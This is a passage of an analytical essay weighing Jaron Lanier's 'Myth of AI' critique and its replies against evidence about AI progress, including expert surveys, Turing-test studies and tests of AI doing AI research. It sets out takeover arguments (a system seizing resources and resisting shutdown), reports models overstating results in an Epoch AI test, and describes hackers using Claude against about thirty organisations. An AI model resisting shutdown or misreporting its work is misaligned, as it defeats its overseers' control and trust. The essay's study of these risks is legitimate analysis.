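Lanier also worried that if we think of computers as people, we will start to think of people as computers, a concern that the Hannah Arendt Center's *Jaron Lanier* (2010) highlighted on the day the essay appeared. His example was Clay Shirky, a professor at New York University, who had suggested that when people forward one another's tweets, real creativity is at work in a kind of global brain. Lanier objected that this credits the network instead of the people who wrote the tweets. He later told The Creative Process that the Turing test has the same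 flaw, because when a judge cannot tell the person from the machine, either the machine may have become more like a person or the person more like a machine.

The charge spread. In 2011 the interviewer who calls himself Socrates introduced Lanier with the headline that the singularity was "a religion for geeks". In *The sheer stupidity of artificial intelligence*, Appleyard (2014) wrote of a "geek religion" in Silicon Valley that diminished humanity by exalting machines.

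### What Lanier meant by a myth

During 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the most detailed argument for that fear. Lanier was thinking about the news reports when he visited John Brockman, the editor of the online magazine Edge, that November. He talked for an hour without interruption, and Edge published the talk as an essay. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) therefore reads like speech and repeats some of its arguments.

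Lanier began with the US Supreme Court's declaration that corporations are people. Companies such as Google and Amazon, he said, are essentially algorithms, so the legal idea that a company is a person was merging with the technical idea that an algorithm is one. The blogger Rick Searle warned in *Is AI a Myth* (2014), on Utopia or Dystopia, that some of the people who promote the personhood of AI also profit if the public comes to see their companies' software as a person.

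Lanier then distinguished two meanings of "AI". One is a set of techniques, such as recognising faces or proving theorems. He admired these and had helped to develop some of them as chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition. The other is a mythology in which all the techniques are leading to a new form of life that will surpass humans and take over. When he called AI "fake", he meant that the mythology "adds a layer of religious thinking to what otherwise should be a technical field". He thought that people who looked forward to the takeover and people who dreaded it were reacting to the same story.

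Open to Debate's *Artificial intelligence isn't just technology, it's also a religion* (2022) distinguishes research, such as a program that beats a champion at the board game Go, from ideas closer to religion, such as a promise that your personality will live on as a chatbot after you die.

None of this implies that machines will never think. According to Searle, a Vanity Fair article that same month reported that Lanier expected humanlike machines by about 2100. If that report is right, his date was close to Chalmers's.

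Lanier also accused the technical world of "historical determinism", the belief that superior machines are bound to come. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) separates writers who think a transformation by AI is inevitable from those who think it likely. Vinge called it inevitable in 1983, and Kurzweil called the singularity our destiny. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that it depended on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, neither of which was guaranteed. Lanier's accusation is therefore fair to Kurzweil but not to Bostrom's stated view, though Fisher and Severini suspect that a sense of inevitability returned in *Superintelligence*. They also point out that believing in AI's importance gives people a reason to race for it, which may help bring it about.

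Lanier said the AI mythology does several kinds of damage. These should be considered separately from the forecast of superintelligence, because the damage could be real even if the forecast is true.

### Promises and winters

Lanier complained that AI enthusiasts overpromise, a criticism he thought everyone in the field would recognise. Every few years, he said, they announce that AI is about to drive a car without help or hold a full conversation. When it fails to, investors and governments withdraw their money, startups collapse and researchers lose their careers. People in the field call these periods AI winters. The best-known one came in the 1980s, but a reader of Searle's article, who had studied under one of the first computational linguists, described an earlier case. The US government spent heavily in the 1950s and early 1960s on software to translate Russian, then stopped in the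 mid-1960s because good translations seemed to be getting further away.

This damage was real, but it shows only that the forecasts had the wrong dates. Both of Lanier's examples have since come true. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and chatbots now hold conversations on almost any subject. British investors who lost their savings in the railway mania of the 1840s had also believed promises that were correct about railways but false about profits.

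Not everyone who expected superintelligence made promises of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), put more weight on late dates for human-level AI than the leading AI scientists in a recent survey did. The institute was therefore unlikely to cause the next AI winter.

### Recommendations with no baseline

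Lanier next complained about software that recommends films, books and romantic partners. People want to get along with others, he said, so when a program tells them what they like, they tend to accept it. He thought Netflix's recommendations in 2014 mainly distracted customers from how few films it had to stream. He did not much mind this, since theatres have always employed somebody to stand outside and promote the show.

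Lanier's deeper concern was that nobody could tell whether a recommendation system was measuring people's tastes or shaping them. The system learns from customers' choices, but if they chose from its earlier recommendations, those choices partly reflect its own influence. To measure taste properly, it would need what Lanier called an observatory, a group of people its recommendations had never influenced. Without one, it learns only which manipulations work. He feared that this would lead to "a rise of nonsense" more than a rise of evil.

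An experiment from 2006 supports him. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited more than 14,000 people to listen to songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some listeners saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others were split into groups and also saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. In the groups that saw the counts, hits were bigger, and a song could do well in one group and badly in another. The best songs rarely did very badly, so the download counts partly reflected taste, but they were a poor measure of it.

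The same experiment weakens Lanier's claim that there is "no way to know". The listeners who saw no download counts served as a control group. Netflix or Amazon could create one by withholding recommendations from randomly chosen customers and comparing their choices with those of other customers. Whether anyone can know depends mostly on what companies decide to measure and whether they publish it.

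It is also hard to see what the mythology has to do with it. Download counts had this effect even though no listener could have mistaken them for a mind. Someone who believes AI is dangerous also has no reason to reject the complaint. If fairly simple programs can already steer what millions of people read and whom they meet, and nobody can say how much, that is a reason to worry about more capable ones.

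### The translators behind the curtain

Lanier thought the economic damage was the most serious, and he explained it through automatic translation. Researchers had spent about three decades looking for a compact algorithm that could translate between two languages using their dictionaries. The linguist Noam Chomsky's work had suggested that language has an elegant core, so the search was reasonable, but nobody could make the approach work. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by collecting a very large number of translations that people had made and writing software that matched the phrases of a new document against them. The output was clumsy but usable.

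Lanier loved the results of automatic translation but objected to presenting them as the work of a machine. Slang and current events change daily, so the companies have to keep collecting new examples from millions of translators. The translators don't know about this and receive nothing for it, while their pay and prospects decline.

Lanier rejected the usual comparison between people who lose work to a new technology and the makers of buggy whips, whom nobody should have propped up. Whip makers lost their living because drivers no longer needed whips, he replied, whereas translation software still needs translators. He also rejected the argument that translators are compensated by free online services. He thought this confused free services with the security of wages, savings and property, which exist because people get sick and old. A musician who lives from one evening's playing to the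 next, for example, has no income on the day her child is ill, and free services do not replace it.

This is the best supported of Lanier's complaints, and much of the later argument about AI has been over the same point. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train their models. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled in a suit by several authors against the AI company Anthropic. He held that training a model on books the company had bought was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. That September Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

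The settlement confirms that AI companies depend on the work of people they had not asked or paid. It gives less support to Lanier's remedy. Anthropic paid authors because it had taken pirated copies of their books, and under Alsup's ruling it owed nothing to authors whose books it had bought second-hand. Lanier wanted people to earn a continuing income from the examples they provide, which the ruling does not require.

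Lanier's diagnosis is also doubtful. He blamed the mythology of AI for the failure to pay the people whose work it uses, because the illusion of an independent artificial creature depends on ignoring them. But he said himself that recording musicians, photographers and investigative journalists had suffered in a similar way, and file sharing and free news ruined many of them without any belief in AI being involved. A company that can get its materials for free has a sufficient reason not to pay, whatever its engineers believe. The mythology may make it easier to forget the suppliers, but Lanier offered no evidence that a company without it would treat them better.

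Whoever is to blame, the complaint has no bearing on whether the forecast is right, because a machine could become more intelligent than any translator even if the translators were still owed money.

### Coal, brains and acceleration

Lanier also accused computer scientists of pretending to understand the brain, a habit he called "premature mystery reduction". He said that nobody knows how the brain represents most kinds of thoughts, and that claiming otherwise confuses young scientists and leads to broken promises. Michael Jordan, a prominent machine learning researcher, had said much the same a few weeks earlier. Jordan said it would take decades or even centuries to understand the brain's deep principles.

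Lanier's example was the Human Brain Project, a large programme that the European Union had begun to fund in 2013 and that had already angered many neuroscientists. The project initially aimed to simulate a whole human brain, but it ended in 2023 without doing so.

Some people answered that understanding was growing exponentially and would therefore be complete soon. Lanier called this absurd, because even if you are accelerating, you cannot say when you will arrive without knowing how far you have to go. Fisher and Severini mention a good early example, though they do not connect it with Lanier. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a law of acceleration. He later extended it to human thought, though he could not have learned from coal figures what thought was accelerating towards, and calculated that progress would be rising in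 "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The objection is a good one against Kurzweil, who expected to get to human-level machines by modelling the brain region by region. It does not count against machine intelligence in general, as Lanier's own account of translation shows. IBM's researchers got usable translations without finding out how a brain understands a sentence. They gave up looking for the principle and collected examples, and the chatbots of the 2020s came from a much larger version of the same approach.

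### Pyramids

Lanier then said that for decades, technically minded people had rejected traditional religion and tried to build something more scientific, but had ended up with new versions of the old superstitions. He said they awaited an end of days, a threshold they called the singularity or superintelligence. They expected a being to run the world after that, one that people might pray to or perhaps influence and should regard with "terrified awe".

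Lanier also compared the owners of the largest computers to a priesthood. In the history of religion, he said, people have often given up power to serve a god when they were really serving the elite that spoke for it. The workers who built the pyramids, for example, heard that they were for a deity. In the same way, the computers' owners could say that the translators were helping the AI, although the money went to the owners.

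Lanier added that the subject is hard to discuss because "AI" refers to both the techniques and the mythology, so a critic of one sounds like an enemy of the other. He thought traditional religion had the same problem. He liked many religious believers and many of the people who had grown rich from the internet, a group in which he included himself.

Lanier's comparison with religion is thinner than Geraci's. He cited no texts, and looking forward to a threshold is not specific to religion, since the smallpox campaign had one too. Some writing about superintelligence does describe a godlike ruler, but the people Lanier was answering did not propose praying to it. Worshippers do not usually choose their god's goals, whereas Bostrom and MIRI wanted engineers to work out in advance what goals a superintelligence should have.

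Lanier's comparison to a priesthood implies that those who spread the belief profit from it, which can be checked. This is true of companies that sell AI, as Geraci later observed about Altman, but less true of the people whose warnings had prompted the essay. Hawking had nothing to sell. Musk is a harder case because he helped found OpenAI a year later.

Lanier proposed separating AI's techniques from its mythology, much as one can admire religious art without accepting the doctrine. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* and a companion post on the same blog compare this to a wall between church and state and question whether anyone could build it. They draw on the historian David Noble, who argued in *The Religion of Technology* that Western technology and Christianity have been entangled for about a thousand years. The blog suggests that if people have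 a deep wish for transcendence, suppressing it in one place will only make it emerge in another. Noble's history is better evidence of religious influence than anything in Lanier's essay. But it covers spaceflight and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and both of those technologies worked regardless of what their makers had hoped for.

Brockman had invited other contributors to respond in Edge's Reality Club. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly took up the word "myth". He argued that people reserve the name "AI" for whatever machines cannot yet do, and once a machine can do it, they call it something else, such as machine learning. AI will therefore always be in the future, and in that sense always a myth. This was a fair description of how people had talked for decades, but companies now apply the name to many of their products. Even if people did keep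 changing what they call AI, that would not tell us what machines will be able to do.

### The assassination drone

Lanier used a thought experiment to address the fear that had prompted the conversation, that AI might destroy civilisation. Suppose somebody invents a small assassination drone that anyone can make cheaply on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print so many that nobody can find them all, and start killing people at random. In another, a self-directed AI takes over the printers and does the same thing. Lanier asked whether it makes any difference which of these happens.

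Lanier thought AI made no difference to the danger from drones. He said the danger came from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, and that enough drones controlled by a purely random process would be just as bad. He thought society had to stop such drones from spreading, which would take some new form of political order. He said nobody in the technology world wanted to face that, and so they lost themselves in fantasies about AI. He added that no existing algorithm was good enough to run the drones anyway.

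Lanier was right that controls on dangerous equipment work against more than one kind of enemy. A government can track explosives without knowing who wants them. But his thought experiment also depends on the two attackers doing "exactly the same thing", and therefore the same harm. Lanier assumed that a very intelligent machine would behave like a gang of teenagers, which is the point in dispute.

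MIRI replied in a note that saying the AI component hardly matters was like saying that humans rule the planet because of our actuators, such as hands, and not because of our intelligence. Chimpanzees also have hands, and stronger arms than ours, but humans keep them in zoos. Teenagers who lost their printers would probably lose their campaign, but a more capable opponent would look for another factory or persuade somebody else to do the job, much as generals act through other people and seldom fire a gun themselves.

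MIRI also mentioned the trading software that nearly bankrupted the American firm Knight Capital, which lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, before anyone could react. MIRI used the case against Kelly, who had written that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. Against Lanier, the case shows only that software can do great damage without any physical device. The software was faulty rather than clever, which fits his remark about random processes.

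A better test came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Claude looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems and wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at a speed no human team could match, while people stepped in at a handful of decisions. Models have since become considerably better at hacking.

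People chose the targets in that case, as they do in Lanier's first scenario, so it is not an example of a machine acting on its own wishes. But the AI component was neither ambiguous nor unimportant, because it let a few people do the work of many. Counting every computer on a network as an actuator could save Lanier's argument, but his policy would then mean controlling most of the equipment in the modern world, and controlling the AI might well be easier.

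### Moonshine

Other Reality Club contributors questioned the evidence for the danger or explained the fear as a projection. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law. MIRI answered that neither it nor Bostrom made that argument, and that most areas of AI had no measure of progress to plot on a curve.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of evil robots project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Evolution made some men want to dominate others, but a machine can be intelligent without having that desire. His point is a good criticism of many films and, if correct, explains the myth better than religion does. MIRI agreed that intelligence and goals are separate, but said this separation was the source of the danger. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as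 it can. More computers would help, and people might switch it off, so it has a reason to seize resources and remove the people, without hating them or wishing to rule them.

The last reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, best answers the charge of mythology. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and fellow contributor, had suggested that the gap between impossible and possible might be centuries. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, answered that it is sometimes hours, and gave nuclear energy as his example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. The next day, while crossing a street in London, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

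The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong to dismiss something, but it exaggerates the speed. Szilard had an idea in 1933 but did not know which element would work, and the first reactor did not run until 1942. Experts have also correctly dismissed many other ideas as moonshine. Russell said that nobody needed a proof, only a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal, and he did not claim that the story proved anything about AI.

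He agreed that many arguments for the danger were unconvincing, especially those that relied on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. His own argument began with the ability to make good decisions, meaning decisions that achieve whatever goal the designers specified. That goal may not match what people value, which is very hard to write down. He also argued that any sufficiently capable system would try to keep running and acquire resources, because both help it do its job.

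Russell put part of this mathematically. If a system is optimising a function of *n* variables, and the goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a company might tell a program to make deliveries as fast as possible, and let it set the routes, the vans' speed and the drivers' rest breaks. The goal does not include rest, and shorter breaks speed up deliveries, so the program would cut the breaks to nothing, without any malice towards the drivers. Russell compared the problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

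The myth Lanier described was about a new creature, alive and superior to us. Russell's argument doesn't involve such a creature, and it would be the same if everyone agreed with Lanier that computers are not people. It also answers the thought experiment about drones, because Russell noted that a capable system on the internet would already have billions of screens and most of our infrastructure within reach. The argument cannot establish that such systems will exist. On that question, Russell mostly reported that senior researchers had become more optimistic in the past few years and correspondingly more concerned.

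Kelly had complained that the warnings relied on fear and overlooked a great opportunity. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* repeats Russell's story about Rutherford and answers this sort of complaint. It argues that engineers who study how a nuclear power station might melt down are not forgetting about cheap electricity.

### "There is no AI"

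Lanier has since stated his view more strongly. A few months after the release of ChatGPT, Lanier (2023) wrote in the Jewish magazine Tablet that there is no AI. He described what people call AI as a new kind of collaboration, in which computers mash up what many people have written and drawn. He thought ChatGPT was about as powerful as earlier programs and had caused a sensation because talking to it was more theatrical.

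His religious comparison had also changed, from one mostly about power and fear in 2014 to one that was now about worship. The year before, he had tried to talk people out of buying NFTs, digital certificates that many bought in the hope of getting rich. "They weren't angry; they pitied me," he wrote, and said he had seen the same look in the eyes of technology billionaires. He compared AI to the golden calf, which the Israelites made and then worshipped as though they had not made it. He argued that the Talmud is also a compilation of many people's words, but its layout shows who is commenting, so nobody mistakes it for a single mind. In his view, AI could be like that if companies showed whose work had gone into each result.

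Lanier was making the same case in 2026. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports a lecture in which he mocked the idea of an "alien angel" that will save us or kill us, but called the technology itself useful. He compared crediting contributors to citation in science, which keeps a chain of evidence intact. On the podcast StarTalk, according to Boran's *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (2026), he said that young engineers who earn a lot and feel like the centre of the universe naturally think they are making God. He also claimed that problems such as security and false answers become tractable once one opens the black box and finds people's work inside.

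Tracing an answer to its sources would help a reader check it, but it would do less about the problem Russell described. The delivery program would cut the rest breaks even if it listed everyone whose data it had learned from.

In a Guardian interview quoted in Jim Nielsen's *Jaron Lanier Interview With The Guardian* (2023), Lanier called the idea of AI surpassing human ability "silly because it's made of human abilities". He said that a car goes faster than a runner, but we do not say that it has become a better runner. That is true, but the car can still hurt the runner. Learning from people also does not limit a machine to what people can do. In 2017 Google DeepMind built a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, that started from the rules and learned by playing against itself, without using human games. It beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

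In the Tablet essay, Lanier wrote that he found efforts to stop AI from killing everyone "unintelligible", since he saw AI as a way of combining people's work rather than a thing. But that view of AI is no reason to think it safe, because combinations of people can do serious harm. The same essay lists corporations and the Chinese Communist Party among the combinations of people that we treat as superhuman beings. Lanier blamed corporations for making climate change harder to address and recalled how many people had starved under the party.

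## What evidence the belief had in 2012 and what it has now

Stuart Russell's reply to Lanier in 2014 relied partly on a report that senior researchers had become more optimistic about human-level AI. Most of the evidence at the time was similarly indirect. No machine came close to humans in general ability, so a careful believer had to argue from trends in hardware, the existence of brains, and expert opinion. This evidence supported the first of Chalmers's three premises, that human-level AI will come, much more strongly than the other two, that AI above the human level will follow and then superintelligence.

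### Chips, brains and evolution

The most popular evidence for human-level AI was the growth of computing power. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues called this the Argument from Acceleration: technology has been speeding up for a long time and will probably continue to for several more decades, so a radical transformation of human life is likely. The evidence of past acceleration was good, but it came mostly from computer chips. Chalmers thought the hard part was finding the right algorithms, and nobody had a trend line for progress on those.

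Even as a forecast of hardware, the trend gave a wide range of dates. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, found that the processing power a dollar buys grew tenfold every 3.7 years by one measure and every 6.4 years by another. They estimated that simulating the firing of every neuron in a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations a second. A million dollars would buy that much by 2019 on the faster trend and by 2042 on the slower one. The faster trend proved far too optimistic. The supercomputer Frontier, which reached 10^18 operations a second in 2022, cost about $600 million.

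Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, was the most detailed engineering case for the first premise. They argued that a computer could work out how a brain would behave from a full list of its parts and connections and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. In their view, nobody would need to understand how the brain produces thought. This gave the project a measurable goal, which they thought AI research in general lacked.

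The weak point was that nobody knew how much detail a brain simulation has to include. If the electrical activity in each small compartment of each neuron matters, the requirement rises from 10^18 operations a second to 10^22. If single molecules matter, it rises to 10^43, and a million dollars would not buy that much computing power before 2111 even on the faster trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if the electrical level of detail is enough. On the slower trend, meeting that date would take a billion-dollar project.

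*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* described many of its own aspects as speculative. It also adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and design experiments to check them. Whatever one thinks of the roadmap's dates, it is hard to describe it as fideism, because people who think they need no evidence do not draw up such lists.

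Evolution provided another kind of evidence, because it shows that ordinary matter can be intelligent, but it doesn't show when people might build an intelligent machine. Birds had always shown that something heavier than air can fly, but nobody could have worked out from them that people would manage it in 1903. Chalmers also acknowledged that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for engineers to repeat.

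Chalmers admitted that the record of AI research counted against an early date. He quoted a joke by the computer scientist Alan Perlis that a year in the field was enough to make one believe in God.

Some of the best evidence of the period arrived just as the fideism paper came out. In the autumn of 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Their neural network had an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. The basic method dated from the 1980s but had needed more examples and faster chips, and the team trained the network on two graphics cards made for video games. Hardware trends were therefore better evidence than Chalmers supposed, although they could not have shown which program would make use of the faster chips.

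### What the experts expected

Surveys from before 2012 offered little support for the belief. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) collects the earlier ones. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never". Two later polls produced earlier dates, but they had only 21 and 35 respondents, and both took place at meetings for people already interested in such machines. Thorstad notes that a panel of experts was particularly hostile to the singularity hypothesis.

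In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran the survey that believers came to cite. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. They put the question to 549 people in four groups, including the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, and 170 replied. The table gives each group's median answers.

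| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Conferences on human-level AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |

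The 29 replies are the most interesting, because these researchers had no special attachment to the singularity. But 29 is a small number, and people who thought the question silly may have ignored it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a speaker at one of the conferences, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. To check whether the researchers who had not replied held different views, Müller and Bostrom chose 17 of the most-cited ones and pressed them to answer. Only two did. Both gave earlier dates than their group's average, which is mildly reassuring, but we can learn almost nothing from two replies about the 69 who never answered.

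The respondents also disagreed about how anyone would build such machines. When asked which approaches would contribute most, 48 percent of the whole sample chose cognitive science, 40 percent neural networks, 37 percent faster hardware and 36 percent large datasets. Developers combined the last three to build the chatbots of the 2020s. None of the most-cited group chose brain emulation, so their predicted dates can't be counted as support for Sandberg and Bostrom's route. Among those at the conferences on human-level AI, 46 percent chose it.

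Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to offer well-founded predictions. They noted that forecasts tend to put AI about 25 years away, whenever they are made. The answers still bear directly on the fideism paper, which had set a limit of a century. Someone who shared the median views of the most-cited group would have given human-level machines a 90 percent chance by 2070, and superintelligence a 50 percent chance within 30 years of that. Multiplying the two gives superintelligence at least a 45 percent chance by 2100, though this figure is rough because the two medians may come from different people. It is too low to count as belief in the singularity, but it conflicts with the paper's judgement that human-level AI looked "highly unlikely".

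Larger surveys have not made expert opinion much more dependable. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). As VentureBeat reported, the respondents gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task within about three years. They put the 50 percent chance at 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. But when asked about the full automation of all occupations, which ought to be nearly the same thing, they put the 50 percent chance at 2116. A 69-year difference caused by wording shows that most respondents had no settled forecast.

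### Beyond the human level, as it looked in 2012

The second premise had some precedents. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with special-purpose hardware, and by 2006 a program on an ordinary personal computer could do the same. Human ability was plainly not a natural limit in chess. Chalmers wrote that an opponent might deny the general premise by supposing that people happen to be about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level. He found neither idea very plausible. But chess is a narrow skill, and nobody had yet built a general intelligence to improve.

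Believers had almost no data for the third premise. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff set out a version of the argument based on speed. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work that their designers do, and machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. Infinite speed is physically impossible, and the calculation is not evidence that machine designers could keep up the pace, because it assumes they could.

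Chalmers made the question easier to test by restating it without the word "intelligence". He wrote that the argument needs only some ability that lets systems with more of it build systems with still more, and he gave programming as an example. If other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with it, they will explode too. Nobody could measure this in 2012, because no machine did any appreciable part of the work of designing AI, but researchers were measuring it by 2026.

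### The toddler and the Turing test

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" doubted the first premise, citing two observations about the computers of its day. One was that a sharp toddler could converse better than any of them, which was probably fair. Apple's Siri, released in 2011, could set an alarm but could not follow a conversation for long. IBM's Watson had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions that same year, but it could not hold a conversation.

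The claim has been false for years. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged messages for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. The participants were students and paid online volunteers. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it over the real person as the human in 73 percent of its games.

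Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games. *Who are you?* (2026) also stresses how strongly the results depend on the prompt. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model tested without the instructions, won 21 percent, slightly less than the 23 percent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The test measures how human a program seems, and it is a poor measure of intelligence, since GPT-4o knew vastly more than ELIZA. Judges mostly made small talk, and some reasonably took a gap in knowledge as a sign that they were talking to a person.

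Later work suggests that the result does not depend on English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that the Finnish language and culture would expose a model's imitation. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. That is too few games to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but the judges would have quickly identified a toddler.

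The fideism paper also said that Turing's prediction about conversation by the year 2000 had fallen completely flat. Turing had expected that after five minutes an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly. By Jones and Bergen's numbers, GPT-4.5 met that standard even without its persona, since judges identified the human in 64 percent of those games. Turing's date was about 25 years too early. The 21 enthusiasts who answered a 2009 poll guessed too late. Their median date for an even chance of passing the Turing test was 2040, though some may have had a longer test in mind.

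### From a beginner's program to the Riemann hypothesis

The paper's other observation was that no machine could write even a beginner's program from a mathematical specification. This was doubtful at the time. For example, a computer can mechanically turn the specification "the smallest prime larger than *n*" into a program that tries *n* + 1, then *n* + 2 and so on, until it finds a number that meets the specification. The same method works whenever an answer exists and a computer can check it. The resulting program may be too slow to use, but a computer in 2012 could have produced it.

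Those computers could not read an ordinary exercise and write a sensible solution. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It can also find better methods than people had found. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists sought a way to find one in time proportional to the network's size without relying on chance. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog.

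Mathematics provides even stronger evidence. That same month, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong contributor djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

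These proofs also undermine an answer the fideism paper gave to anyone who cited a machine's achievements. The paper dismissed perfect chess because exhaustive search could achieve it. But exhaustive search can also find proofs: a program can write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one until it reaches a proof. If that made proofs unimpressive, the work of the greatest human mathematicians would be unimpressive too. In both chess and mathematics, the difficulty is finding the answer without searching everything, and machines have become better at this than people in a growing number of cases.

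### Does AI speed up the making of better AI?

The evidence on Good's loop is much more mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the laboratory's internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, and the laboratory attributed its score to more computing power and organisational investment.

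A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to take a different view. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, he said that recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a laboratory would slow down without help, and AI's contribution may be keeping the pace steady. AI would then be improving itself without an intelligence explosion, much as in Chalmers's case of shrinking returns. But both statements come from a company with an interest in how people see its progress, so tests by outsiders are useful.

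Epoch AI, a research group, ran one such test and described it that October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

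Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, also from October, tested a narrower skill, choosing which experiments to run. On eight open-ended research tasks, the models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate held throughout, the best model that December was about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

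The two results are compatible, because Epoch AI's task required a new idea while *TasteVal* supplied the question. Many good scientists are excellent at choosing the next experiment but never invent a method. The models passed the best experts at choosing experiments while remaining far behind at inventing a training method, so human level was not a single threshold. In the skills where machines caught up with people, they surpassed them within months, which supports the second premise for those skills. Because progress was so uneven across skills, Chalmers's sequence of AI, then AI+, then superintelligence describes events rather badly.

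Neither test shows a loop. Companies were spending more on training throughout this period, and that alone might explain why models became better at research. Supporting the third premise would require evidence that models better at research made the next improvement come faster or go further. DeepMind's index, the nearest thing to a direct measurement, had risen at a steady rate. Work outside the laboratories suggests that output may lag because speeding up one stage of a job leaves people waiting for the others. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

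### Being right and being justified

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" says that its verdict would stand "regardless of what the future holds". Later events cannot refute the verdict, because whether a belief is justified depends on the reasons someone has at the time.

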